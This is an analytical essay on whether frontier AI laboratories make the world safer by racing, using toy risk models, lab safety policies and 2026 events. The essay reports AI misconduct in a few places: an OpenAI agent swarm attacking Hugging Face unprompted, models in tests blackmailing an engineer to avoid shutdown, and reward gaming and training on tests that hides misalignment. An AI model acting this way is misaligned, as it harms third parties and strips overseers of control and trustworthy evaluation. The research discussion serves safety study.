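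In this essay, Anthropic predicted rapid progress from the growth in computing power, accepted that progress might slow or halt, and concluded that people have to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate". It did not say that powerful AI would arrive whatever Anthropic did. Kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes a passage that makes this stronger premise explicit and refers readers to "our core views". The passage describes Anthropic's position as a calculated bet that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones.

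That sentence is a conditional, and it may well be true. But it supports building AI only if powerful AI is coming regardless, and people can accept that premise in a weak sense and then use it in a strong one. Even if powerful AI will arrive eventually whatever one company does, that company might still affect when it arrives, how much testing it gets first and how many companies are competing. A laboratory can ignore its own effect on the danger only if it changes none of these.

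Anthropic's conduct at the time suggests that it thought it could affect the pace of AI progress. It generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up that progress. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The essay also warns against safety research that "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that it never discusses the company's incentives or how its actions will affect other laboratories. The objection is a little harsh, given the warning, but the essay doesn't estimate the effect on other laboratories, and the case can't be judged without that estimate.

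The other leading laboratories make different arguments. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also asks for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. It emphasises scientific discovery, national security and the benefits of competition. Those are mostly reasons why the safe branch would be better, so they belong in the within-branch term. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators. They may be right, but a company's entry into frontier development may still have sped up its competitors.

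### Working the test

Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 0.20 if a careful laboratory stayed out. If it enters, it has a 0.3 chance of leading the field, and its precautions would then reduce the risk to 0.12. If another laboratory leads, the risk is still 0.20. Entry gives a total risk of

0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.176

which is 2.4 percentage points lower than before. But a new competitor may also make the others hurry. Let m be the factor by which this extra haste multiplies the risk, whoever leads:

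| m | Total risk if the laboratory enters | Change from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.176 | −0.024 |
| 1.1 | 0.194 | −0.006 |
| 1.2 | 0.211 | +0.011 |
| 1.3 | 0.229 | +0.029 |

Entry breaks even when m is 0.20 / 0.176, or about 1.14. In general, if the laboratory has a chance q of leading and would cut the risk by a fraction d when it leads, entry lowers the risk only if

m < 1 / (1 − q × d)

Here q is 0.3 and d is 0.4. The original risk of 0.20 does not appear in the formula, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on the threshold.

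Saying that powerful AI is coming regardless sets m to 1, which makes the test far too easy to pass. A laboratory with a 1% chance of leading, whose systems would be 1% safer than its rivals', could then claim to make the world safer by joining.

A laboratory can also mislead itself by picturing only the future it is working towards, in which it leads. Even if m is 1.2, the risk in that future is 0.144, well below 0.20, so entry looks like a success. But in the other 70% of cases, a less careful laboratory leads, and entry has raised the risk from 0.20 to 0.24.

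The threshold for m is easier to grasp as a length of time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He gave no figure, so suppose a year's delay would cut the risk by a quarter. Reaching those levels a year sooner would then multiply the risk by 4/3, and reaching them about five months sooner would multiply it by 1.14, the break-even factor. The more a delay would reduce the risk, the less a careful laboratory can speed up progress before it reaches that factor, and if a year's delay would halve the risk, the limit would be about two months.

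Amodei's answer for the early years is that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment with them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, moving the whole timetable forward lost little useful safety research, as long as the later period, when the models were worth studying, became no shorter. But governments and other institutions lost time to prepare, and any competitors attracted by the early progress would still be racing in the later period.

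The test counts only the chance of catastrophe. With m at 1.2, entry lowers the chance of safety from 0.80 to about 0.789. By the earlier break-even rule, entry would still be worthwhile if it raised the value of the safe outcome by more than 1.4%, with catastrophe valued at zero. A company could argue that its entry would do this by speeding up medical advances or by keeping authoritarian governments from building AI first. It would then be claiming that the benefits justify some added danger, and could no longer say that it was making AI safer overall.

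### What defenders say

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". He says Anthropic aimed to make the total danger from AI lower than it would have been without the company. This is the comparison the test makes, and it is a better argument than the appeal to inevitability.

Amodei expects much of the reduction to come from influence on other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff. When recruits say that a particular practice brought them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have told them. This is only his account,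 and a company can show interest in a practice without doing it well. The evidence of influence on the law is firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

Suppose this influence lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.18 when another laboratory leads. The total risk before any acceleration falls to 0.162, and the break-even value of m rises from 1.14 to about 1.23. Entry would then be justified even if it multiplied the risk by 1.2.

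A laboratory can have some influence without being in front, however. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counters that Anthropic's approach induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to "the top". Suppose dropping back would reduce the laboratory's chance of leading from 0.3 to 0.1 and m from 1.2 to 1.05. Leaving aside influence, the total risk would be 0.202, compared with 0.211 at the front. If m at the front were only 1.1, the total risk there would be 0.194, and the laboratory would do better to stay. So someone who is glad that a careful laboratory exists still has to ask separately whether it should be in the lead.

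In 2023, Anthropic gave safety research on the strongest models as its reason for staying at the frontier. Published research can help whichever laboratory leads. If it cut everyone's risk by 10%, it would turn an m of 1.2 into 1.08, and entry would again reduce the total risk. But research counts only if it needed the newest model and nobody else would have done it in time. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" about alignment. That is a good reason to study them, but it also weakens the argument that safety researchers urgently need the next model.

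The reply closest to "coming regardless" is that the laboratory is replaceable. If it had stayed out, its founders, investors and customers might have supported another company that raced just as hard and took less care. Suppose m is 1.2 for either company, and the replacement would be no safer than the existing laboratories. With an even chance of such a replacement, staying out has an expected risk of 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.22, compared with 0.211 for entering. Entry is better whenever the chance of a replacement is above 28%. A defender can therefore argue for entry without claiming that a replacement was certain, but has to explain why it was likely enough. Few people can raise billions of dollars and recruit leading researchers, which makes full replacement less likely for a frontier laboratory than for one engineer at a large company.

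An established laboratory can't undo the effect of its founding, but it can still choose between continuing, slowing down and stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's September essay, reports a statement from Anthropic that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This argument depends on the new front-runner continuing at much the same speed. It might, but it would also have lost the competitor that gave it a reason to hurry.

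### Evidence that laboratories speed each other up

Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and describes this as a real tension in Anthropic's strategy. Critics think the company has handled it badly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* sets out the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

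Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the pivotal one and says these two companies set the pace. If so, the pace would probably have been different without one of them. But the article also gives a reason to think that progress would have been fast anyway. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, and developers could use vast amounts of text that was already in digital form.

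A young company that catches up with the leaders also shows investors that others could do the same, and its revenue suggests what those others might earn. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei deplored, and that it was talking about a $30 trillion market as it prepared to go public. That figure presumably attracts money to its competitors too.

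AI systems have begun to speed up the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic's safety policy recommends much stronger precautions at certain thresholds, one of which is a doubling of the rate of progress with AI probably accounting for much of it.

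These figures show how fast one laboratory is moving, but m depends on how fast the others would have moved without it. Estimating m would require some idea of when OpenAI and Google would have released comparable models if Anthropic had not existed. The evidence makes an m of exactly 1 hard to defend, but it doesn't show whether m is above or below 1.14.

### What happens to safeguards when a rival goes first

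Most large developers publish frameworks that state which precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, adds an exception. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI says it would

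1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed,
2. publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment,
3. judge that relaxing its own rules would not add meaningfully to the total risk of severe harm, and
4. still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

In principle, the third condition rules out the fallacy, because it requires OpenAI to ask whether its own act changes the chance of severe harm. Showing that a rival behaves badly isn't enough. Whether OpenAI can meet the condition depends on the danger. If anyone can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, a second model that gives the same help may add little risk. But each additional system is another chance to lose control. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%.

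The clause could also affect what rivals do beforehand. A developer that wants to release a model without safeguards may worry less about standing out if it expects others to relax theirs afterwards. The fourth condition limits how far safeguards can be relaxed, but "more protective than the least careful company" could still be a low standard. OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

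Anthropic has gone further, changing its commitments before any rival's release forced it to. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a remark Semafor quotes from TIME.

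The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do in any case from its recommendations for the whole industry. It describes this change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it does make some commitments to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

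This argument compares the danger under each act, so it does not commit the fallacy either. But Anthropic says only that a pause "could" make the world less safe, and adds that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. The length of the pause matters a great deal. A laboratory might well lose its best researchers and its influence if it stopped for two years, but it would lose much less in two months.

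Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the conditions less charitably. He says that Anthropic commits to holding back only when it is in the lead, that it plans to match competitors' strong safety measures unless it tries hard and fails, and that nothing in the policy automatically blocks the release of an unsafe model. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender replies that such commitments were always meant to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that earlier writing about them had discussed escape clauses. If so, the change is less of a reversal than it looks, but the policy also offers little protection until regulation arrives.

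Conditional promises can raise standards as well as lower them. A laboratory that promises to match its rivals' restraint gives them a reason to hold back, but only if they can see whether it keeps the promise. In the models of firms that stop when their rivals stop, a similar ability to observe restraint makes it stable. Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have could therefore do more to slow a race than a longer list of precautions.

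### The statements and delays of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that the number of signatories later passed 1,300 and that both companies supported the statement from their official accounts.

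People who think the pace is fixed would have no reason to ask for tools to change it. But the letter also mentions the intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no single laboratory could risk slowing down. The signatories treated the pace as a choice for the industry and governments to make together. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further, writing that laboratories should start designing mechanisms for changing the pace voluntarily, before the government got involved.

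In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone asking them to. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) states that the company did this to work on safety and security, and describes the decision as a competitive disadvantage.

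The pause shows that a leading laboratory can stop some of its work without waiting for an agreement. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was trying to slow the field. A company whose agents had attacked another company would have reason to stop and improve its safeguards even if it didn't care how fast the field moved.

Amodei's September essay called for slower progress across the industry, and other major developers backed it. On 30 November, *Part 2* proposed a law that would, among other things, limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei still opposed a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. The Straits Times reports that he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but that Anthropic would wait only 14 days. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least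 six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticized the 14 days. He had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. He now thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that people outside Anthropic responded coldly to the proposals themselves. Mowshowitz supported several of them but still objected to the strategy of racing.

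The wait may achieve even less than its length suggests, because researchers can presumably keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research 25% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 11 with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets research back by only about three days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back by 12 to 18. By this measure, the six-week delay to training is the larger concession. If a year's delay cut the risk by a quarter, and the whole field arrived six weeks later, the risk would fall from 0.20 to about 0.193. It would fall by less if Anthropic's rivals carried on as before.

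Nobody yet knows whether restraint by one laboratory encouraged restraint by the other. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay came within months of each other, which might suggest that it did, but both companies may have been reacting to the Hugging Face incident. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites it as well.

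## Judging bets that alignment will turn out to be easy

Slowing down gives researchers more time to work on alignment, which matters most if alignment is hard. People who bet on alignment being easy do so because they think we are doomed anyway if it is hard. Researchers can't change how hard alignment is, but they may be able to improve our chance of surviving if it is hard.

### A bold plan and a cautious plan

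Suppose alignment is hard with probability 0.7. A bold plan moves quickly and relies on simple methods. A cautious plan spends longer on checking and prepares for those methods to fail. These invented figures are the chances of survival:

| | Hard (0.7) | Easy (0.3) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 2% | 95% | 29.9% |
| Cautious plan | 12% | 85% | 33.9% |

The bold plan is ten points better than the cautious plan if alignment is easy and ten points worse if it is hard. Alignment is more likely to be hard, so the cautious plan is better overall by four points. The bold plan would be better if the probability that alignment is hard were below 0.5. People who say "if it's hard, we're lost" are in effect replacing the hard-case figures, 2% for the bold plan and 12% for the cautious one, with zero. The totals then become 28.5% for the bold plan and 25.5% for the cautious one, so the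 bold plan seems better by three points.

Part of the bet's appeal is that alignment is easy in most of the futures in which people survive (75% of them under the cautious plan and 95% under the bold plan). But most of those futures are safe whichever plan people choose. The choice of plan matters more in the hard column, where it makes a difference of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, than in the easy column, where the difference is 3 points.

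The bet would be sound if both plans had a 2% chance of success in the hard case. The hard case would then meet both conditions for ignoring a state, so only the easy case would matter. But the cautious plan is better overall if its chance of success in the hard case is above about 6.3%. Someone defending the bet therefore has to show that this chance is lower than that, not just that survival is unlikely if alignment is hard.

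A large company also has some influence over how hard its own alignment problem is, because it chooses what kind of system to build. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how researchers in the 2010s worried about AI that learned only by trial and error in simulations, and how training on human writing turned out to give models a fair grasp of human values. If the bold plan used a riskier kind of training that raised the probability that alignment is hard from 0.7 to 0.8, its overall chance would fall to 20.6%.

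### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against such bets in an April 2022 essay about "death with dignity". He thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment. In the essay, an imaginary questioner asks whether to act as though their clever scheme will work, since otherwise everyone is dead, and Yudkowsky says no.

He argues instead that if people survive, it will probably be because they kept planning for the situation they were really in, and so were ready when something unexpectedly went well. Suppose ten different surprises could save us, each with a 1% chance, and at most one will happen. A plan built around one of them works 1% of the time. A general plan with a 30% chance of exploiting whichever surprise comes works 3% of the time. This is a good objection to staking everything on one scheme, but it is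 weaker against the broad bet that alignment is easy, because the pessimists could be wrong in many ways.

Assumptions also accumulate when someone meets a discouraging fact, says "if that's true, I'm doomed, so I may as well assume it isn't", and does the same with the next one. Five independent assumptions with a 50% chance each have only a 3% chance of all being true. If a plan is ten points better in that case, it gains 0.3 points overall, so it is a bad choice if it is even half a point worse in all the others. Yudkowsky says that people could reasonably make one such assumption, ever, and that they usually don't keep count. The limit of one is only a rule of thumb, because assumptions that tend to be true together reduce the overall chance less. If all five follow from a single fact that has a 50% chance, there is a 50% chance that all five are true.

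He adds that desperate schemes usually do harm, partly because they take resources away from work that would help if the discouraging facts are true. In the table, this is the drop from 12% to 2%. The harm adds up when several groups each bet on a different assumption. Suppose ten groups each have a plan that relies on an assumption with a 10% chance of being true. Each plan raises the chance of survival by five points if its assumption is true and lowers it by one point otherwise. On average each plan lowers the chance of survival by 0.4 points, and all ten together lower it by about four points, even though every group can describe a future in which its plan helps.

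Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that a scheme in an unfamiliar field that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has no chance. But a much smaller correction can change the decision. If alignment were hard with probability 0.4, the bold plan would have a 57.8% chance of success, compared with 55.8% for the alternative. The bold plan would become the worse choice if its chance of working when alignment is easy were 91% instead of 95%.

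### Counting in log-odds

Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by humanity's log-odds of survival, and called the units dignity points. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With logarithms to base 2,

log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

and each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit. A 50% chance is 0 bits and a 1% chance is about −6.6. Going from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 67%.

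The reasons for using this scale are mostly psychological. When the chance of survival rounds to 0%, doubling it feels pointless, and people may give up or talk themselves into false hope. False hope is more dangerous than giving up, because someone who wrongly believes a plan will work is likely to make bad predictions about other things too. Counting in bits lets people see their progress without believing anything false.

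If each plan has one overall chance of survival, log-odds and probability always rank the plans in the same order. They can disagree if someone calculates the log-odds separately for each state and then takes the average. Here are the bold and cautious plans in bits:

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | −5.6 | 4.2 |
| Cautious plan | −2.9 | 2.5 |

The cautious plan is ahead by 2.7 bits if alignment is hard and behind by 1.7 if it is easy. Its average log-odds are therefore higher whenever the probability that alignment is hard is above about 39%, but it gives the better chance of survival only when that probability is above 50%. Between those values, someone who chooses by average log-odds will pick the cautious plan even though it is more likely to get everyone killed.

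The two measures can disagree far more than this. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. One project raises the chance of survival from 0.01% to 1% if alignment is hard, and another raises it from 50% to 90% if alignment is easy. The first project adds 6.7 bits in the hard case, while the second adds only 3.2 in the easy case. But the second raises the overall chance of survival by 20 percentage points, compared with half a point for the first.

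Someone who wants people to survive should therefore choose whatever raises the probability of survival most. This fits Yudkowsky's account of his own career. He writes that he worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, because a given amount of progress has the largest effect on the probability at that point. One more bit of progress, which doubles the odds, adds about 17 percentage points at 50% but only about one point at 1%.

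### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky's strategy and objects mainly to its name, which suggests a terminally ill patient making peace with death. He prefers "playing to your outs", a term from card games. A Magic: The Gathering player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost always lose, so it is better to plan around drawing the cards that could still win.

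Ladish originally warned against assuming that some particular unlikely scheme will work, though others later used the phrase for the bet that alignment will be easy. He thinks any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that working on one of them is legitimate even if the others are unlikely to come together in time.

He is right about this, as long as the work does no harm if the other parts fail. Suppose survival requires an alignment method, a reliable way of checking it and an agreement that gives researchers enough time. If the last two have independent chances of 30% and 20%, the method matters only in the 6% of cases where both succeed. A researcher choosing between two methods can assume that both will succeed, much as a voter can assume a tie. But to compare this work with a project that doesn't need the other two parts, the researcher has to multiply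 the method's benefit by 6%, so raising the method's chance of success by ten percentage points raises the chance of survival by only 0.6 points.

One reader replied that nobody knows all their outs. A card player knows what is in the deck and can often count the cards that would win, but people working on AI can't make such a count. If they sacrifice everything for the one out they can see, they may destroy others they haven't noticed. Someone sure there is no other hope might, for instance, think a reckless attempt to gain time is reasonable. Another reader compared the sensible policy to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are. Ladish partly anticipates this by saying that playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them. Advice to look for outs is safer than advice to play to them, but it gives people less idea of what to do.

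The rule in Tamsin Leake's forum post against giving up on hard alignment is to multiply each case's probability by the value at stake in it. This works only if "value" means the value that the work adds. If it meant total value, the cautious plan would get 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 points from the hard case and 0.3 × 85 = 25.5 from the easy one, which would wrongly suggest concentrating on the easy case. Leake thinks the hard case is probable enough, and her plan for it workable enough, to justify continuing.

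Leake also says that we should be "cooperating with our counterfactual selves". This could mean that people should follow the policy they would want followed in every situation that looks like theirs. Someone who sees discouraging evidence can't tell whether alignment is hard but solvable, hopeless, or easier than it looks. If they give up on the hard problem, they also give up in the futures where their work would have succeeded. This is a good argument, but it doesn't require any unusual decision theory, because an ordinary expected-utility calculation already includes those futures.

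### Nine wrong predictions

In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, watched people slip into this kind of bet while playing the game Baba Is You. Players normally learn how a level works by moving things around in it. Arnold asked these players to write out a complete solution before moving anything, and to estimate how likely each step was to work.

Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise separately. Each looked at a level, decided it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they found another assumption they wouldn't normally have believed and gave it about 70% too. One of them eventually went down to 60%. They made nine predictions between them, and all were wrong.

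If the estimates had been accurate and independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about 1 in 38,000. They weren't independent, because the same three people made them all, but even three failures at 70% would happen less than 3% of the time. These people were clearly overconfident, though three people are too few to show how common overconfidence is. A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One solved the level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. A third gave about 50% on each of three attempts and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were.

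An obvious objection is that a puzzle always has a solution, so if a level is impossible unless an assumption is true, the assumption must be true. The researchers' mistake was to think they had ruled out every other solution. Suppose an assumption starts with a 10% chance of being true, and there is a 50% chance of another solution if it is false. Knowing that the level is solvable then raises the assumption's chance only to about 18%. To reach 70%, the player would have to be about 95% sure that there was no other solution.

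Nobody has guaranteed that AI alignment has a solution, so even this modest increase isn't justified there. The objection shows that the researchers were reasoning more sensibly than someone who does the same with alignment, but it doesn't excuse their 70%. A person who is that overconfident about a small puzzle has little reason to trust the same feeling about a much harder problem. Alignment researchers do have one advantage over Arnold's players, since they can usually run experiments as they go.

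### Three scenarios for difficulty

Much of the disagreement about whether alignment is easy or hard is about how far experiments can take us. Anthropic's 2023 essay described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are mostly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real risk, but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control an AI that is much more capable than people, so nobody should build it.

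Anthropic planned for more than one scenario. It expected safety research to have the most effect in the intermediate scenario, and planned to gather evidence and raise the alarm in the pessimistic one. It also said it should "always act under the assumption that we still may be" in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence against this. The word "may" means only that the pessimistic scenario is possible. A company that planned only for that scenario would be making the opposite mistake to people who bet on easy alignment.

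Even in the pessimistic scenario, people can still survive by not building the system, so it doesn't follow that we're doomed if alignment is impossible. Suppose that being ready to stop raises the chance of survival in this scenario from 2% to 30%, but lowers it by two percentage points in the optimistic scenario, perhaps by delaying useful technology. If the optimistic scenario has a 30% chance, being ready to stop is worthwhile as long as the pessimistic one has a chance of more than about 2%.

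Chris Olah of Anthropic has proposed a finer scale, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or solving the unsolved P versus NP problem. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, says we are at the easy end if we only have to train away misbehaviour that is easy to detect. But he thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, because by late 2025 researchers had barely encountered the main reasons to expect difficulty. People could still check what models were doing, misaligned models were bad at hiding their misalignment, and companies had done little training on long-term real-world goals, such as running a business. Such training could reward a system for seeking power.

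In early 2024, Hubinger put a 20–25% chance on catastrophic trouble from that kind of long-term training, and a 5–10% chance on trouble from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He has since lowered the second figure to 1–5%, because larger models trained this way have not turned out misaligned, but the danger from long-term training still concerns him most. Lowering the estimate for one specific danger is a better response to good news than concluding that alignment in general is easy. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, thinks he is too cautious, because the way developers built today's systems has already shown that intelligence doesn't always come with ruthless optimisation.

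Some researchers have become much more optimistic. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. They may be misreading the evidence, but they aren't committing the fallacy, because they believe alignment is easy rather than assuming it for lack of an alternative. If the probability that alignment is hard were 0.1, the bold plan would be better by eight points. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, however, judges the problem harder than the steam engine but probably easier than Apollo, guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of the work, and doubts that they will finish in time.

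Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, also quoted by Transformer, says the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, the real figures corresponding to the table's 2% and 12% could be far apart, and betting on easy alignment would then be a serious mistake.

### Having AI solve alignment

Many AI companies hope to avoid solving the hardest version of the alignment problem themselves. OpenAI announced such a plan in 2023, and one of its leaders discusses it in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI wanted to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it solve the rest of the problem, within four years. This is a bet that the first AI researcher will be easy enough to align and can then handle what is hard, which isn't quite a bet that alignment itself is easy.

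Michael Dickens calls this a bad plan whatever the technical details, because the companies think the problem may be too hard for them, don't know how hard it is, and intend to use an untried method when failure could kill everyone. He compares them to a space agency that has only wooden rockets and takes comfort from having switched from maple to oak. He has more respect for a company that says its plan is terrible but that others would do worse. He argues that such a company should also say publicly that it would prefer a coordinated halt, because hiding the danger makes a halt less likely. His objection shows that the plan is dangerous, but whether a company should drop it also depends on what would happen instead.

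Dickens doesn't think we would be safe even at the easy end of Olah's scale. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, he notes that the first steam-powered vehicle had no brakes, because earlier steam engines were pumps, which didn't need them. Its inventor is said to have crashed it into a wall. With superintelligence, an equally simple oversight might leave nobody to correct it. A commenter replies that Olah probably meant that today's methods would keep working all the way to superintelligence, in which case there is no single critical attempt. Dickens and the commenter use "easy" differently. If it means only that mistakes are simple to fix once found, a 95% chance of survival in the easy case is too high for a plan that leaves no time to find them.

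There are still good reasons to try automating alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AI may soon greatly speed up the development of more capable AI, and that human safety researchers are too few and too slow to keep up without similar help. It concludes that people should try extremely hard to make automation work, despite the many ways it could fail.

The best evidence so far covers tasks with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and then looked for improvements. The best methods reduced the misbehaviour for all ten problems, and they also worked on tests the agents had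 not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

This is impressive, but Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks already exist for them. They cite an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks where people can't reliably judge the results, because mistakes would go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) likewise calls it enormously challenging to measure whether alignment research has succeeded. The results are therefore evidence that AI can solve the parts of alignment we can measure, but much weaker evidence about the rest. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough to let AI take over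 from here, and lists dishonesty and reward gaming among the unsolved problems.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research but thinks people must also work on the hard parts themselves. An AI that does alignment research has to be aligned too, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. People who have never worked on those problems won't be able to tell whether the AI is doing well. And in a race, there may be too little time to leave everything until the end.

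Assuming that automation will work can make this human research look like a waste. Suppose automation has a 60% chance of working in time, and the chance of survival is 80% if it works and 30% if it doesn't. A team could work on the hard problems directly, which would add one percentage point to the chance of survival if automation works and six if it doesn't. Or it could improve the automated researchers, which would add four points if automation works and none if it doesn't. If automation works, the second project is four times as valuable. But weighted by the probability of each outcome, the first project adds 3 points and the second adds 2.4.

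That comparison leaves out the main purpose of the second project, which is to make automation more likely to work. If the project also raised that chance from 60% to 62%, it would add about 3.5 points in total and be the better choice. Whether automation works is therefore an act-dependent state for the team. To choose between the projects, the team has to consider how each one changes the chance that automation works, as well as how much each would help if automation works and if it doesn't.

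### How well alignment training carries over

The bet on easy alignment depends heavily on whether a model that behaves well in training also behaves well elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional situations that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

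The researchers got the same result with one twenty-eighth of the data by training the model on quite different examples, in which it gave users thoughtful advice about their ethical dilemmas. This model also did better in a separate, broader audit, so two models can score equally well on a test even though one is better aligned. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on situations like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than its successors in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test itself can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

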